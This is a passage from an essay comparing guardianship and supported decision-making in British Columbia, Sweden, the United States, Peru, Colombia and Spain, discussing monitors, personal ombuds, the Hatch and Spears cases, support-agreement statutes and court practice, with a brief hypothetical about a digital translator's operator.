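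The Act partly makes up for this with a monitor, a second person who watches the representative. If an agreement covers routine finances, the adult must normally name a monitor, or the financial part is invalid. No monitor is needed if the representative is the adult's spouse, a trust company, a credit union or the Public Guardian and Trustee (a provincial official), or if two or more representatives have to act unanimously. In other cases a monitor is optional.

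A monitor must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the representative is following section 16. She may visit the adult and speak with him at any reasonable time, and anyone who has custody or control of him must not hinder her. If she suspects a breach, she must tell the adult and the representatives why, and she can demand the accounts. If she still has reason to suspect one after that, she must inform the Public Guardian and Trustee. When a monitor dies or resigns, the representative's authority stops until she is replaced or a court decides that no replacement is needed, unless the monitor was optional and the agreement provides otherwise.

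### How a personal ombud starts work

An adult in British Columbia has to know someone who is willing to be named, while the Swedish system is for people who may know nobody. According to Engman's (2009) overview for Socialstyrelsen, Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, a government inquiry in the early 1990s found that people with psychiatric disabilities were the worst off of all disabled groups. The state paid for ombuds in ten places for a trial period and began to fund them permanently in 2000. The idea came from case managers in the United States and Britain, who arrange services for patients. Unlike many of them, an ombud has no responsibility for treatment. An ombud also takes no official decisions about the client.

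The best-known service is PO-Skåne, a non-profit association in the far south of Sweden. According to Johansson's *Personligt ombud* (2013), it grew out of one of the trial projects and was founded by the local branches of two national organisations, one for people with mental illness and one concerned with schizophrenia. By its twentieth anniversary it had supported thousands of people, according to SocialPolitik's *Stöd helt på klientens villkor* (2021).

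PO-Skåne has no application forms, because many of the people it wants to reach are afraid of official procedures. Clients can get in touch themselves. Relatives, landlords and the state debt-collection agency also suggest people, and the ombuds go out looking for others. Zero Project's *Personal Ombudsmen Enhance Self-Determination* (2019) describes the steps that follow. The ombuds make contact, find a way of communicating and build a relationship before they start a dialogue about what the person wants. They have no offices, because they think an office signals power. They meet clients at home or in town.

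One of Johansson's interviewees, Inger, was 71, had lived with depression and anxiety since her twenties, and had no relatives. Her ombud, Ylva Landin, talked with her every week and helped her appeal against decisions about her housing support. Inger said she would not have gone to the social services without Landin. After a meeting with officials, an ombud goes over what they said, since a frightened client may have misunderstood it. Landin thought the officials liked this because they could trust that the client had understood them. Inger's one complaint was that nobody was officially on duty at weekends.

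### Acting only on the client's commission

In Zero Project's *Personal Ombudsmen in Sweden*, Maths Jesperson of PO-Skåne gives the rule that an ombud does only what the client tells him to do, whatever he himself thinks is good for the client. He told Johansson that a client may care more about taking fewer medicines, or about the meaning of life, than about the flat or daytime activity that social services have in mind. The ombud must take the client's side and be ready to do nothing, even when the family, the neighbours and the council all want him to step in.

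Engman describes a case in which this went badly. A man leaving hospital wanted his own flat, and his ombud backed him against the advice of the professionals around him. He couldn't manage there and eventually moved to supported housing, where he was very happy. The professionals thought he had been through an unnecessary failure, while the ombud thought he was happy there because he had been able to try the flat first. There is no way to know who was right. But the professionals' advice would have seemed just as sound if he had been able to manage in the flat, and following it would then have denied him a home of his own.

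An ombud may have to take a client's side against the social services, so the ombud should be independent of them. Engman describes the role as separate from the employer's other work in organisation and preferably in premises, even where a municipality employs the ombud. Landin thought that PO-Skåne's ombuds could press an appeal harder than municipal ones because they were not opposing the body that paid them. This is only partly true. The council does not employ PO-Skåne's ombuds, but Zero Project explains that municipalities pay the association through contracts that usually run for two years. A council that was tired of appeals could let its contract lapse.

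Record-keeping also differs from what one would expect of a social service. Luleå kommun's *Personligt ombud (engelska/english)*, a page from a municipal service in the north, states that the ombuds have a duty of confidentiality and keep no client records. PO-Skåne begins and ends a contact orally. Without a file, a psychiatrist or caseworker has nothing to request, and a client can admit to things he would hide from both. But if he later claims that his ombud ignored his instructions, there is no file to check his claim against.

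### What the evaluations found

Engman reports that Socialstyrelsen's evaluation of the trial projects found that clients spent less time in hospital, had steadier housing and received more of the services that disability law entitled them to. In 2005 Socialstyrelsen told the government that the programme saved society money. According to its later summary, its 2014 follow-up again found that the service worked well and improved clients' lives. These are good results, but Socialstyrelsen has coordinated the permanent programme since 2000, so it was judging its own work in the later reports. Steadier housing and fewer days in hospital also do not show that clients were making their own decisions, and a measure of housing stability would count the man who tried the flat as a failure.

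Ekermo (2005), in *Personligt ombud*, looked more closely at whether ombuds took the client's side. Ekermo, a lecturer in social work, did the study for the Board and the county administrations. It covered 12 services in four counties, none of them Skåne, with 29 ombuds and about 350 clients. He surveyed the ombuds, interviewed 36 clients and 15 relatives or friends, sat in on ten meetings between clients and authorities, and discussed the results with four groups of clients.

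Clients rated the service well. They most valued having an ombud with them at meetings, because officials treated them better and help came sooner. Most would trust an ombud only once they knew that the ombud did not belong to an authority. But Ekermo also found clients asking whose side the ombud was on. At the meetings he watched, ombuds either sat as silent witnesses or helped clients find words, and none took charge or pushed the officials. He suspected that ombuds were gradually shifting from helping clients deal with authorities to helping authorities deal with clients. Outreach, which was prominent at PO-Skåne, brought in hardly any new clients in the four counties.

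He also found that clients became dependent on their ombuds and were therefore careful about criticising them. This makes the favourable assessments less reliable, including those in his own interviews. A client may become afraid to disagree with an ombud even if the ombud never forces anything on them.

### Sweden in 2025 and 2026

According to the latest official figures (Rundlöf Bolin, 2026, *Lägesrapport om verksamhet med personligt ombud, bidragsår 2025*), 351 ombuds worked with 10,561 clients in 252 of Sweden's 290 municipalities in 2025. The Council of Europe's *Personal Ombud Programme* gives 310 ombuds and more than 6,000 clients for 2014. If the two counts are comparable, the average has risen from about 20 clients per ombud to about 30. Nearly two thirds of the services had waiting times in 2025, mostly of 20 to 70 days, though two municipalities reported up to a year.

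Municipalities ran most of the 116 services, and other providers, including PO-Skåne, ran only 6 on their behalf. Rundlöf Bolin also cites reports that some municipalities treat the ombud as another social service, and that some employ the same person as both ombud and social services caseworker. The Board warns that this could erode the independence the role depends on. A client who tells her ombud that she has stopped taking her tablets, or has an undeclared lodger, may be telling the official who handles her case.

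Socialstyrelsen reviewed the whole system in 2023. It concluded that services lacked a clear definition of whom they were for and that they handled reports of faults in the welfare system unevenly. By the spring of 2026 the government had not responded, though it had put more money into the programme. Socialstyrelsen's *Fördelning av statsbidrag 2026 för verksamhet med personligt ombud* (2026) sets the state grant at 521,110 kronor for each full-time ombud, up from 392,251 the year before.

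### Payment, dismissal and checks

The state grant covers part of an ombud's salary and the municipality pays the rest, so the client pays nothing. Uppsala kommun's *Redovisning av verksamhet med personliga ombud 2024 och ansökan om statsbidrag 2025* reports that the grant covers about two thirds of the cost. A representative in British Columbia is normally unpaid but can recover expenses from the adult's assets. She can be paid only if the agreement names the amount and a court approves it, and never for certain kinds of health care decisions. Neither system gives the person a budget to hire a supporter, as user-controlled personal assistance does for practical help.

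Unpaid representatives don't answer to an employer, but there may not be enough of them. Czech law has a similar agreement between a person and an assistant they choose, which a court must authorise. Mental Health Europe's *Implementing supported decision-making* reports that people had made only 155 of these agreements by the end of 2016, partly because many people, particularly those in large institutions, knew nobody suitable. An isolated adult in British Columbia can name the Public Guardian and Trustee, but that means relying on a public official rather than someone they already know and trust.

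Swedish clients can end the support at any time, and at PO-Skåne they need only say so. In British Columbia the adult must give written notice to every representative and to the monitor, and must be capable of making the agreement he wants to revoke. This requirement is easy to meet for an everyday agreement, since wanting the representative to stop is itself evidence of capability. But someone who no longer understands a section 9 agreement cannot revoke it. The woman who refuses medication in every crisis was asking for this restriction, though she may bitterly regret it. Swedish clients are formally freer to leave, but Ekermo's findings suggest that many would hesitate to do so, and a client who wants a better ombud may have to join a queue.

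British Columbia has much stronger outside checks than Sweden. Besides the monitor, anyone can raise an objection with the Public Guardian and Trustee about undue pressure, neglect or a representative who ignores her duties, and the official can investigate and go to court. This comes close to the third-party challenge listed in paragraph 29 of the Committee's Comment. In Sweden, each service has a management group. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2013:522) om statsbidrag till kommuner* (2019), its members come from the municipality, regional health care including psychiatry, the employment service and the social insurance agency. Organisations of patients and relatives need only be invited. Most members represent bodies that ombuds are supposed to put pressure on. The group is useful for hearing about gaps in services, but its membership rules do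 not make it suited to checking whether an ombud did what a particular client wanted.

### A supporter who has to go through the operator

Both systems suggest that the company that runs the translator should not also supply her supporter. British Columbia's ban might already cover the company's staff, since the Act counts shelter as personal care, but a legislature would do better to name operators, their employees and anyone they pay. Even that would achieve little if the supporter could reach her only through the operator's system. The operator could block the call, listen to it or change what each of them heard. Encrypting the call would not help, because the translator's mind, at one end of it, runs on the operator's computer. The operator could also show her a false supporter, or have the real one talk to an edited copy of her. To be independent, a supporter would need pay that the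 operator could not cut off and a right to contact her without the operator's permission, like the monitor's right to visit. Somebody outside the company would have to control the computer while they talked, and be able to check before and afterwards that she was the same person, unedited. Her supporter, unlike the ombuds in Luleå, would also have to keep a record, because the operator could erase the conversation from her memory once she was back on its machines.

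## Jenny Hatch and Britney Spears: two guardianships in the United States

Jenny Hatch had friends who were ready to help her make decisions, which many clients of a Swedish ombud lack. For about a year, a Virginia court order let other people decide whether she could see these friends. The pop singer Britney Spears spent nearly fourteen years under a similar arrangement in California while she kept recording and performing. The United States has not ratified the UN convention, so neither woman could invoke Article 12. State law governs American guardianship, and California calls it conservatorship.

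### The petition against Jenny Hatch

Hatch, who has Down syndrome and an IQ of about 50, had worked for about five years at a thrift shop in Virginia. In March 2012 she hurt her back in a bicycle accident, and the shop's owners, Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, took her into their home. They later let a caseworker move her to a group home because, the Press Herald (2013) reported, they believed this was the only way for her to get a Medicaid waiver, which pays for care at home and in the community. After getting the waiver, she returned to Morris and Talbert on 6 August. Two days later her mother and stepfather, Julia and Richard Ross, petitioned for guardianship.

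The Rosses wanted the power to decide where Hatch lived, whom she saw and what medical treatment she had. They were happy with the group home, which they thought was the safest place for her. Her grandmother said Julia Ross had arranged her life to be never more than twenty minutes from her daughter. Peter Blanck, who has written books on American disability law and testified for Hatch, called the Rosses' request "kind of a civil death" and said he could not recall any contract as restrictive.

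Soon after the petition, the court put Hatch under temporary guardianship. The order, quoted in Martinis's *State Guardianship Laws and Supported Decision-Making in the United States* (2021), gave the guardians power over her visitors, health care, education and residence. She lived in a series of group homes and could not go to her job or her church. The National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making's *Jenny Hatch Justice Project Trial Information* reports that staff took away her phone and laptop and would not let her see her friends. Her legal team, which included Martinis, joined the case in February 2013. At first, the lawyers could see her only if they promised not to discuss the case with her.

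These details come from Hatch's side, but the order's wording confirms the most important one, the guardians' control over visitors. Hatch objected by running away from several of the homes. Talbert testified that she kept telling him she hated it and asking him to come and get her.

### The order of August 2013

The trial took three days in May and three more in July and August. The judge, David Pugh, had to decide whether Hatch was an incapacitated adult who needed a guardian and, if so, who that should be. Her lawyers argued that Virginia law allowed guardianship only as a last resort, and that she already had an alternative. They presented evidence that she relied on friends to help her understand, make and communicate her choices. Expert witnesses said that this support made her more independent and improved her life.

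On 2 August, Pugh said he believed Hatch did need a guardian, but that he had taken her preferences into account. He appointed Morris and Talbert for one year, with authority over medical and safety decisions only. Hatch kept all her other rights. He also ordered the couple to help her move to supported decision-making by the end of the year. The guardianship expired in August 2014.

Martinis describes Hatch as the first person in the country to win the right to choose where and how to live by using supported decision-making. This description is generous, because the order gave her guardians. Under the UN Committee's definition as corrected in 2018, her last year under guardianship would still count as substitute decision-making, because the court had removed her legal capacity for some decisions. The court was also confused about what support means. A supporter helps a person make her own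 decision, but the order explains the guardians' task by quoting an expert on "substituted judgment", under which a guardian makes the decision that the person would make if she could.

Hatch moved back in with her friends and returned to the shop, as she had asked. By Martinis's account, she has lived and worked as she wants ever since. But the judge had made her employers her guardians, and employers benefit from an employee's work. The limits he set gave her some protection, since Morris and Talbert had no general power over her affairs and their authority ended after a year.

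### Britney Spears at work

Spears's conservatorship began in 2008. It controlled her finances, personal life and medical decisions, and her father, Jamie Spears, ran it for many years, according to Michigan Public's *Britney Spears' conservatorship has finally ended* (2021). Conservatorship is meant for people who cannot manage their money or look after themselves. During hers, Spears released four albums and headlined a show in Las Vegas for four years.

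Somebody might be able to learn a two-hour show and still be unable to judge the contract for it. That would be a reason to help her with contracts, but it would not explain why other people needed control of her medical care and personal life as well. Most American guardianships are just as broad. Martinis cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of the guardianships sampled gave the guardian full powers.

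Spears has said that for most of those years she masked her true feelings about the arrangement. She began to speak about it publicly in the summer of 2021. According to WHYY's *Britney freed* (2021), she then publicly demanded an end to the conservatorship, hired her own lawyer and had her father removed from power. On 12 November 2021, Judge Brenda Penny terminated the conservatorship of both her person and her estate. *Free at last, Britney Spears calls end of conservatorship 'best day ever'* (Richwine, 2021) reported that the hearing lasted 30 minutes and that nobody opposed the termination.

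The judge ended the conservatorship on the ground that it was "no longer required", which does not establish when it stopped being required or whether it ever was. Nobody argued for keeping it, so the court had no conflicting evidence to resolve. The conservatorship had lasted since 2008 but ended within months of Spears's public complaint, so the case for keeping it cannot have been very strong by then. She could presumably have complained earlier, but the people she would have been complaining about controlled her money and her medical care.

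### Guardianship as a way to take property

In *The Political Economy of Conservatorship*, Harris (2024) argues that American guardianship has always been a means of taking resources from people, with disability as the excuse. She traces this from Native Americans in colonial New England to free Black people in the South before the Civil War, and then to Native Americans again in the allotment period, when the federal government divided tribal land into individual plots. Black people in some southern states could not make contracts, move freely in public or go to court without a white guardian, even to prove that they were free. Many of these guardians were wealthy slaveowners, and the states collected taxes and fees linked to the system.

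Harris places Spears in this line when discussing how conservatorship extracts labour and resources from private estates. She also includes Michael Oher, a former American football player who challenged his conservatorship in 2023. We know from history that guardianship can serve this purpose very well, but not how often it does so now. By Harris's figures, more than 1.3 million Americans are under conservatorship and their assets exceed $50 billion. That is an average of roughly $38,000 each, and few of them could earn what Spears did from her Las Vegas shows.

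Harris answers that guardians can also extract money from public programmes such as Medicaid and Social Security, so they can profit from controlling someone who isn't rich. Hatch's waiver, for example, provided public money for someone who had little of her own, though nothing suggests that her parents were after it. Harris also explains that the real rate of abuse is hard to know because states keep many hearings and files private, so the public hears mainly about celebrities and egregious frauds.

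Spears earned an unusual amount and drew unusual public attention, but the financial incentive in her case was common. Conservators and their lawyers can ask the court to pay them from the estate they manage. Harris would consider abolishing conservatorship altogether, though she acknowledges that the stakes are high for people with significant disabilities who need help with daily life and decisions.

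### Support agreements from Texas onwards

In 2015 Texas became the first state to recognise supported decision-making agreements by statute. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021) is the first systematic review of these laws and traces their design to British Columbia's representation agreements.

If the bus driver lived in Texas, he would fill in the state's form or a similar one, naming his sister as his supporter and listing the areas where he wanted help, such as health, money or housing. She could collect information for him, explain his options and tell other people what he had decided, but she would have to keep his information confidential. Texas law would also make her a fiduciary, so she would have to act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest. Kohn considers this the most valuable right in any of the statutes. No court would have to approve the agreement or find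 that he lacks capacity.

He would then take the agreement to his bank. Kohn describes very different rules for what the bank must do with it:

| Jurisdiction | Must others rely on the agreement? | Who is protected from claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Yes, with no stated exceptions | Others who rely on it in good faith |
| North Dakota | Yes, unless they have cause to believe the supporter is abusing the person, or know that the agreement is invalid or over | Others who rely on it in good faith; supporters, unless grossly negligent, reckless or guilty of intentional misconduct |
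| District of Columbia | Yes, unless they have substantial cause to believe the person needs protective services | Others who rely on it reasonably and in good faith |
| Indiana | They may rely on it unless they know it is invalid | Others who accept or reject it in good faith; supporters who act in good faith |

Suppose the sister tells the bank that her brother wants to close his savings account when he does not. If the bank believed her in good faith, the immunity would normally prevent him from suing it. He could still sue his sister, but in North Dakota he would have to show more than ordinary carelessness.

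By March 2021, ten states and the District of Columbia had supported decision-making statutes. California and Virginia have since added their own, bringing the total to at least twelve states by 2026, and probably more. Virginia's legislators were slow to follow the example of the state's own court. According to the National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making, a resolution that asked only for a study failed in a House committee in 2019, and a bill failed in 2020. The Code of Virginia now defines support agreements in its guardianship chapter.

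Kohn attributes the spread of these laws to an unusual alliance. Parents disliked the cost and intrusion of guardianship, disability campaigners liked the language of the UN convention, and conservatives liked a reform that cost little and left families alone. Manitoba had taken a different approach and required the province to provide people with support, which costs money.

### Evidence on whether support works

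In 2013 Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell reviewed whether supported decision-making was a viable alternative to guardianship. They observed that people with cognitive and intellectual disabilities tend to have preferences about their daily lives, but may need extensive support to understand their options and get what they prefer. In 2021 Kohn still considered it unknown how far such support could replace guardianship. The evidence that it helped people with intellectual disabilities decide for themselves came from a handful of pilot studies.

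Organisations that work with disabled people have produced much of this evidence. One example is the *SDM Pilot Project Final Report* (2021) from The Arc of Northern Virginia, an advocacy group. Such groups are well placed to recruit participants, but they also want the model to succeed. The participants who volunteer probably also have someone suitable to name as a supporter, which many people in institutions do not. Kristin Booth Glen, who wrote about the first year of another pilot, found that good agreements came from discussion and negotiation between the person and their supporters. Her finding is useful for drafting agreements, but it does not show whether people's lives improved.

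Research on the sense of control offers more indirect evidence. Psychologists have found that people who feel in control of their lives tend to have better physical and mental health. Kohn expects supported decision-making to strengthen this feeling even where it does not improve the decisions. Martinis cites studies that link self-determination to a better quality of life among people with intellectual disabilities. Causation may partly run the other way, because people whose lives are going well get to decide more.

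Martinis and three co-authors, including Blanck, reviewed the guardianship laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Two of them each scored the laws on six yes-or-no criteria. They found that 11 jurisdictions mentioned or recognised supported decision-making as an alternative to guardianship, and seven of these met all six criteria. Thirty-one jurisdictions required courts to impose the least restrictive form of guardianship. In 44, people under guardianship had a right to take a meaningful part in decisions about their lives, but only 24 required guardians to consider or follow their wishes.

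The article reports that 41 jurisdictions, or 84 per cent, require courts to consider less restrictive alternatives, but 84 per cent of 51 would be 43. A bigger limitation is that the review counts statutes, so it cannot show what judges or supporters do. Hatch's lawyer and one of her expert witnesses also had reason to hope they would find that her case had changed the law.

Under one of the new laws, a probate judge in Maine must rule out supported decision-making before appointing a guardian. The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime* reports that some judges were unsure how to do this because the law gave them little direction. One judge had written supported decision-making into limited guardianship orders in a few cases, much as Pugh did.

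The national figures also show no sign that guardianship is disappearing. Martinis cites estimates that the number of adults under guardianship rose from 500,000 in 1995 to 1.5 million. Most of that period came before the first support-agreement statute, so the rise is weak evidence against supported decision-making. The estimates are also unreliable, and the National Council on Disability's federal report *Beyond Guardianship* has a section on the guardianship system's lack of data.

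Support may also have a limit that no statute can remove. Christine Bigby and colleagues suggested in 2017 that people with more than a mild impairment may be unable to make decisions even with help, and that the supporter then needs some authority to act for them. For people with advanced dementia, Whitlatch and Diller (2022) propose a form of facilitated decision-making in which supporters work out what the person wants from their life history. This preserves more of the person's legal status than guardianship does.

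### Kohn's case against the agreements

Kohn favours supported decision-making but thinks the agreement statutes undermine it. Anyone may already ask friends for advice, and a ban on this would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech and association. She therefore argues that the statutes add very little to a disabled person's rights, while giving new powers to supporters and new protections to banks and doctors. They can also make an agreement hard to leave. In Alaska, the person must end it before two witnesses or a notary and notify the supporter, so someone who needs help with paperwork may need the supporter's help to end the agreement.

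Her most serious complaint is that Alaska, Delaware and Nevada allow a supporter to enforce a decision without the person's involvement. She imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps raising the subject. After a quarrel with the friend, the person agrees not to see him again. Without asking again, the supporter blocks the friend's number and tells him to stay away. A quarrel that might have lasted a week becomes permanent, even though the person made the decision and nobody lied.

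Undue influence is difficult to detect because it can look the same as good advice. Elyn Saks, a professor who has schizophrenia, has described being held in hospital under a 15-day emergency order and wanting to contest a longer commitment. Her father, a lawyer, urged her to admit herself voluntarily, because otherwise she would probably have to report the commitment every time she applied to practise law. She thinks he was exactly right, but a father who wanted her out of the way could have given the same advice.

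Kohn also points out that people with cognitive disabilities underreport abuse in other settings, even when they have somebody to tell. A dishonest supporter could keep showing a copy of the agreement after the person had ended it. The statutes she reviewed require no minimum training or meaningful character test for supporters, although guardianship reformers had worked for decades to introduce such checks. She compares the agreements to powers of attorney, which people have abused so widely that critics call them a "license to steal".

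Campaigners for the statutes have answers to much of this, although many of their arguments were in print before Kohn's article. The American Civil Liberties Union maintains that a formal agreement lets doctors, bankers and lawyers accept a disabled person's decision without fear of a lawsuit. Glen argues that they will accept agreements only if legislation requires it. The bus driver might reasonably give up a claim he would probably never bring against his bank in exchange for an account he uses every week. Some campaigners also opposed fiduciary duties because they feared that fewer people would agree to be supporters. They also argue that people with supporters are less isolated and therefore harder to exploit.

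They can also ask whether guardianship is any safer. Kohn says that modern law generally requires guardians to follow the person's own wishes, and she accuses the model's admirers of comparing guardianship in practice with an idealized version of support. But her description of modern guardianship relies heavily on what statutes require. The National Center for State Courts' *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship* notes that no formal mechanism ensures that a guardian has seriously considered those wishes. Kohn's predictions about exploitation are likewise based on comparing the agreement statutes with powers of attorney, and she does not show how often supporters have abused an agreement.

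On balance, she is right about the power to enforce decisions alone, which a legislature could remove without losing anything the bus driver needs. Her fear that banks will obey a supporter they suspect is less convincing, because Indiana also protects a bank that rejects an agreement in good faith, and North Dakota and the District of Columbia make exceptions for suspected harm. She would rather encourage agreements that have no legal status of their own, bar courts from taking away decisions that a person can make with help, and have the state provide support. Those reforms would protect people better but cost more.

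Legislators have also begun to restrict who may be a supporter. California's *Welfare and Institutions Code* (2023) bars a person from becoming or remaining a supporter if the disabled adult has made an allegation against them under the state's elder abuse law or has obtained a protection order against them. An analysis from the Florida Senate describes a 2022 bill that would also have excluded landlords, their employees and people paid to provide other support services. That rule might have disqualified Morris and Talbert if Hatch had paid them rent. The Florida rule would suit the translator better than California's, because her operator is in effect her landlord and she cannot make an allegation about an edit she has not noticed.

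### Complaints and earnings

Hatch could run away from a group home, and Spears had fans who campaigned for her release. The translator could not leave her operator's computers by herself, and any complaint she made would have to pass through them. A court that heard nothing from her might assume she was content, as people could easily have assumed about Spears for thirteen years. If the operator were also her guardian and kept part of her translation fees, it would have a reason to keep telling the court that she could not manage alone, and the better she translated, the stronger that reason would be. An order like Hatch's would be safer for her than one like Spears's because it would lapse after a year unless somebody persuaded a court to make another.

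## Peru, Colombia and Spain: laws that set out to end guardianship

Peru in 2018, Colombia in 2019 and Spain in 2021 tried to replace guardianship in order to carry out Article 12, whereas the American states that recognise support agreements have kept guardianship alongside them. But all three countries' laws still let a judge appoint someone to help a person who has not asked for help. Legislators needed a power like this for people in a coma or with advanced dementia. Within a week of the Spanish law taking effect, Spain's Supreme Court also used it on a man who could clearly explain why he did not want help.

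### What each law abolished

In 2017 a chamber of Peru's Supreme Court ruled that guardianship was compatible with the UN convention. For that reason, Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho (2023), in *La capacidad jurídica en la jurisprudencia peruana*, consider it a success that Legislative Decree 1384 was enacted at all a year later. Colombia and Spain later passed laws with the same aim but different mechanisms.

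| | Peru, Legislative Decree 1384 | Colombia, Law 1996 | Spain, Law 8/2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it abolished | Guardianship on grounds of disability | Guardianship of disabled adults | Declarations of incapacity, and full guardianship of adults |
| What replaced it | Supporters whom the person chooses; court-appointed support for people who cannot express a will | Support agreements, advance directives and court-appointed support | Arrangements the person has made; failing those, a *curador* who normally assists and exceptionally represents |
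| Who appoints a supporter | The person, before a notary or judge; in exceptional cases a judge alone | The person, before a notary or conciliator; otherwise a family judge | The person, for instance in a notarised document; otherwise a judge |
| Existing guardianships | Courts restore capacity on their own initiative or on request | Full capacity returns once a court has reviewed the case | Courts review every case and adapt it to the new rules |

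Peru's abolition of guardianship is incomplete. Gobierno del Perú (2024) presents the decree as following the social model of disability, which locates the problem in people's surroundings rather than their impairments. Yet the Civil Code still restricts the capacity of habitual drunkards, drug addicts, spendthrifts and people who manage their affairs badly. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho warn that a court could use these categories against disabled people. For example, a Peruvian bus driver who could no longer keep track of figures might be placed under guardianship for managing his affairs badly, even though his disability is no longer grounds for it.

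Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1996 de 2019* (2019) has better protections when a support agreement is made. Before the bus driver signs, the notary must talk to him without his sister in the room and check that the agreement is what he wants. The agreement lasts at most five years. If he has nobody he trusts, a family judge can give him a "personal defender" from the state ombudsman's office, which would help the isolated people whom the Czech and British Columbian systems tend to miss.

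Under the same law, once the bus driver has an agreement that covers selling his house, he must use his supporter when he sells, or a court can annul the sale. He need not take his sister's advice, and the law expressly protects his right to make mistakes. But she could delay a sale she disliked by not turning up, at least until he went back to the notary to end the agreement. Under paragraph 29 of the Committee's Comment, a person may refuse support at any time, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets a court annul a sale made without it.

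In Spain, judges now have one main tool, the *curatela*. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 589/2021, de 8 de septiembre de 2021* (2021), it can range from help with a single daily activity to full representation, and the judge must specify which. It may never consist only of taking rights away. Sánchez Calero Arribas describes the reform as replacing the disabled person's best interests with attention to their will, wishes and preferences.

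Each old guardianship needs a court hearing before it can end, so ending them takes longer than passing a law. In February 2022, a family court in the Colombian town of Ubaté was reviewing a guardianship case from 2013 (Juzgado Promiscuo de Familia de Ubaté, 2022). Later that year, in a ruling published by Rama Judicial, the Colombian judiciary, another court summoned two people on its own initiative. It gave them two months to appear with an assessment of whether one of them needed support. Someone still has to obtain such an assessment, although public bodies must provide it free.

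### Thirty-four Peruvian rulings

By February 2021, Peru's public registry had recorded 1,351 appointments of supporters by notaries and courts. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho studied 34 of the court rulings, ten about supporters the person had supposedly chosen and 24 about people who supposedly could not express a will. They asked family courts to send their decisions, and the rulings came from only four of the country's 34 judicial districts, so the sample does not represent Peru. If anything, the courts probably sent the rulings they considered most defensible.

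The voluntary cases took eleven months on average, only two months less than the others, although there was usually nothing to dispute. Six of the ten concerned pensions or insurance. A notary should be quicker, but notaries charge for the work and many refuse it. The researchers saw these refusals firsthand while training notaries in Lima and accompanying people through the process.

Relatives made the request in nine of the ten voluntary cases. Judges interviewed most of the people concerned, but often in stiff legal language and without explaining what a supporter does. One person, asked which acts needed support, mentioned cleaning the house, going for walks, travelling and going to the beach. Another approved of his parents because he loved them and they were patient with him. These answers have little to do with contracts. A third person told the court that they did not want support,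 but the court asked for a psychiatrist's favourable opinion instead of closing the case.

The worst appointment was made in Lima, for an injured person whom police had found and taken to hospital. In the interview, the person answered questions and agreed that they needed somebody to take decisions for them. That should have led to a conversation about whom they wanted. Instead, the court appointed the director of the shelter where the person now lived, or whoever held that post in future. British Columbia would not let an adult choose even the cook at his care home as his representative.

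### Reconstructing a person's will

The hardest cases concern people who express nothing that anyone can understand. The Committee's standard for them is the best interpretation of will and preferences, and both Peru and Colombia wrote it into law. Put together, their rules give roughly this procedure:

1. The court tries to get an answer. Peruvian law demands "real, considerable and pertinent efforts", including plain language, attention to gestures and help from someone the person trusts. If an answer comes, the person chooses a supporter or does without one, and the remaining steps fall away.
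2. The court identifies the act that needs a decision, such as consent to an operation. A general inability to decide is not enough. A Colombian judge may not rule on any act outside the case.
3. The court collects evidence about this particular person: what they said in similar situations, how they have lived, what they like and believe, how they react now, and what people close to them know. Colombian law adds whatever new technologies become available.
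4. The court chooses a supporter by looking at trust, friendship, shared life and care as well as kinship. The person who applied has no special claim.
5. The supporter acts on the interpretation and somebody checks. In Colombia the supporter must explain to the judge every year how each action represented the person's will.

Suppose the bus driver has had his second stroke, cannot communicate, and needs nursing that only the sale of his house would pay for. He once told a colleague who had sold up and moved to the coast that he would rather be cold in his own kitchen. But a neighbour remembers him saying that he dreaded becoming a burden on his sister. A nurse notices that he sleeps better after an afternoon at home. This evidence conflicts, and neither country's law ranks it, though British Columbia's Act does put past instructions ahead of values. Both countries' lists also end by allowing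 any other relevant consideration, so his sister's opinion of what is good for him can easily influence the decision again.

Best interpretation and best interests will often lead to the same decision, since most people want to be warm, fed and free of pain. Best interpretation has a real advantage when someone has unusual priorities. If a friend testifies that the bus driver would have hated the nursing home, that is evidence on the main question, while under the older standard it might only supplement a doctor's report. This advantage depends entirely on someone finding the friend, and it is smaller than campaigners tend to suggest, because modern guardianship laws often direct guardians to consider a person's wishes too.

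In the Peruvian sample, Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho found no real effort to learn what the person would have wanted about the act in question. Because the rulings did not record the person's wishes, nobody could later check whether a supporter had respected them. Of the 24 rulings about people who supposedly could not express a will, 14 did not mention the article of the Civil Code that requires best interpretation, and in 11 the court held no interview. Ten relied at least partly on the person's need for care, as the old guardianship system had. One woman with dementia gave confused answers to some questions, and the court did not try to put them more simply. In another case, a daughter said that her mother had been able to speak before the hearing, and the judge proceeded as if she had not.

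A prosecutor in Lima objected that one court had renamed the procedure and covertly kept the old regime. The court disagreed but gave no reasons.

These courts arguably never tried best interpretation, so their decisions don't show that it makes no difference in practice. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho accept that the courts had an excuse, because a judge who hears only from the close family cannot know that the person had a best friend or a cousin in another town.

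Even a conscientious judge would have to decide how far to trust the people who interpret a person's wishes. In one case, a man applied to become the supporter of his brother, who had schizophrenia, so that he could collect the brother's pension and sell the family house. The brother was hard to follow at the hearing. When he said "take me home", the applicant explained that he meant their sister's house, where they often took him when he asked. That may have been true, but the applicant also had the most to gain of anyone in the room if his brother did not mind where he lived. The court took no steps to guard against the applicant's influence.

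### A refusal in Oviedo

The Spanish case concerned a man, called Damaso in the published judgment, who had no trouble making himself understood. In October 2018 he was 66 and lived alone in a flat in Oviedo, with no known close relatives. He took home objects and food from rubbish bins and hoarded them. His neighbours had written to the public prosecutor about the state of the flat, and said he had not seen a doctor for years. A forensic doctor diagnosed Diogenes syndrome, a pattern of hoarding and severe self-neglect, with a possible personality disorder.

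The prosecutor asked a court to determine Damaso's capacity and appoint support. Damaso replied that he had no illness that would justify it. When the judge interviewed him, he was precise and coherent. He said that he took only things in good condition and that any smell came from food he had recently left out. He also said he saved money by not spending it, and mentioned a deposit of 150,000 euros and several properties. The judge found that his condition had not caused urgent or immediate danger to him or anyone else, but still modified his legal capacity and made the regional government of Asturias his guardian for the sole purpose of entering the flat, as often as it thought fit, to clean and tidy.

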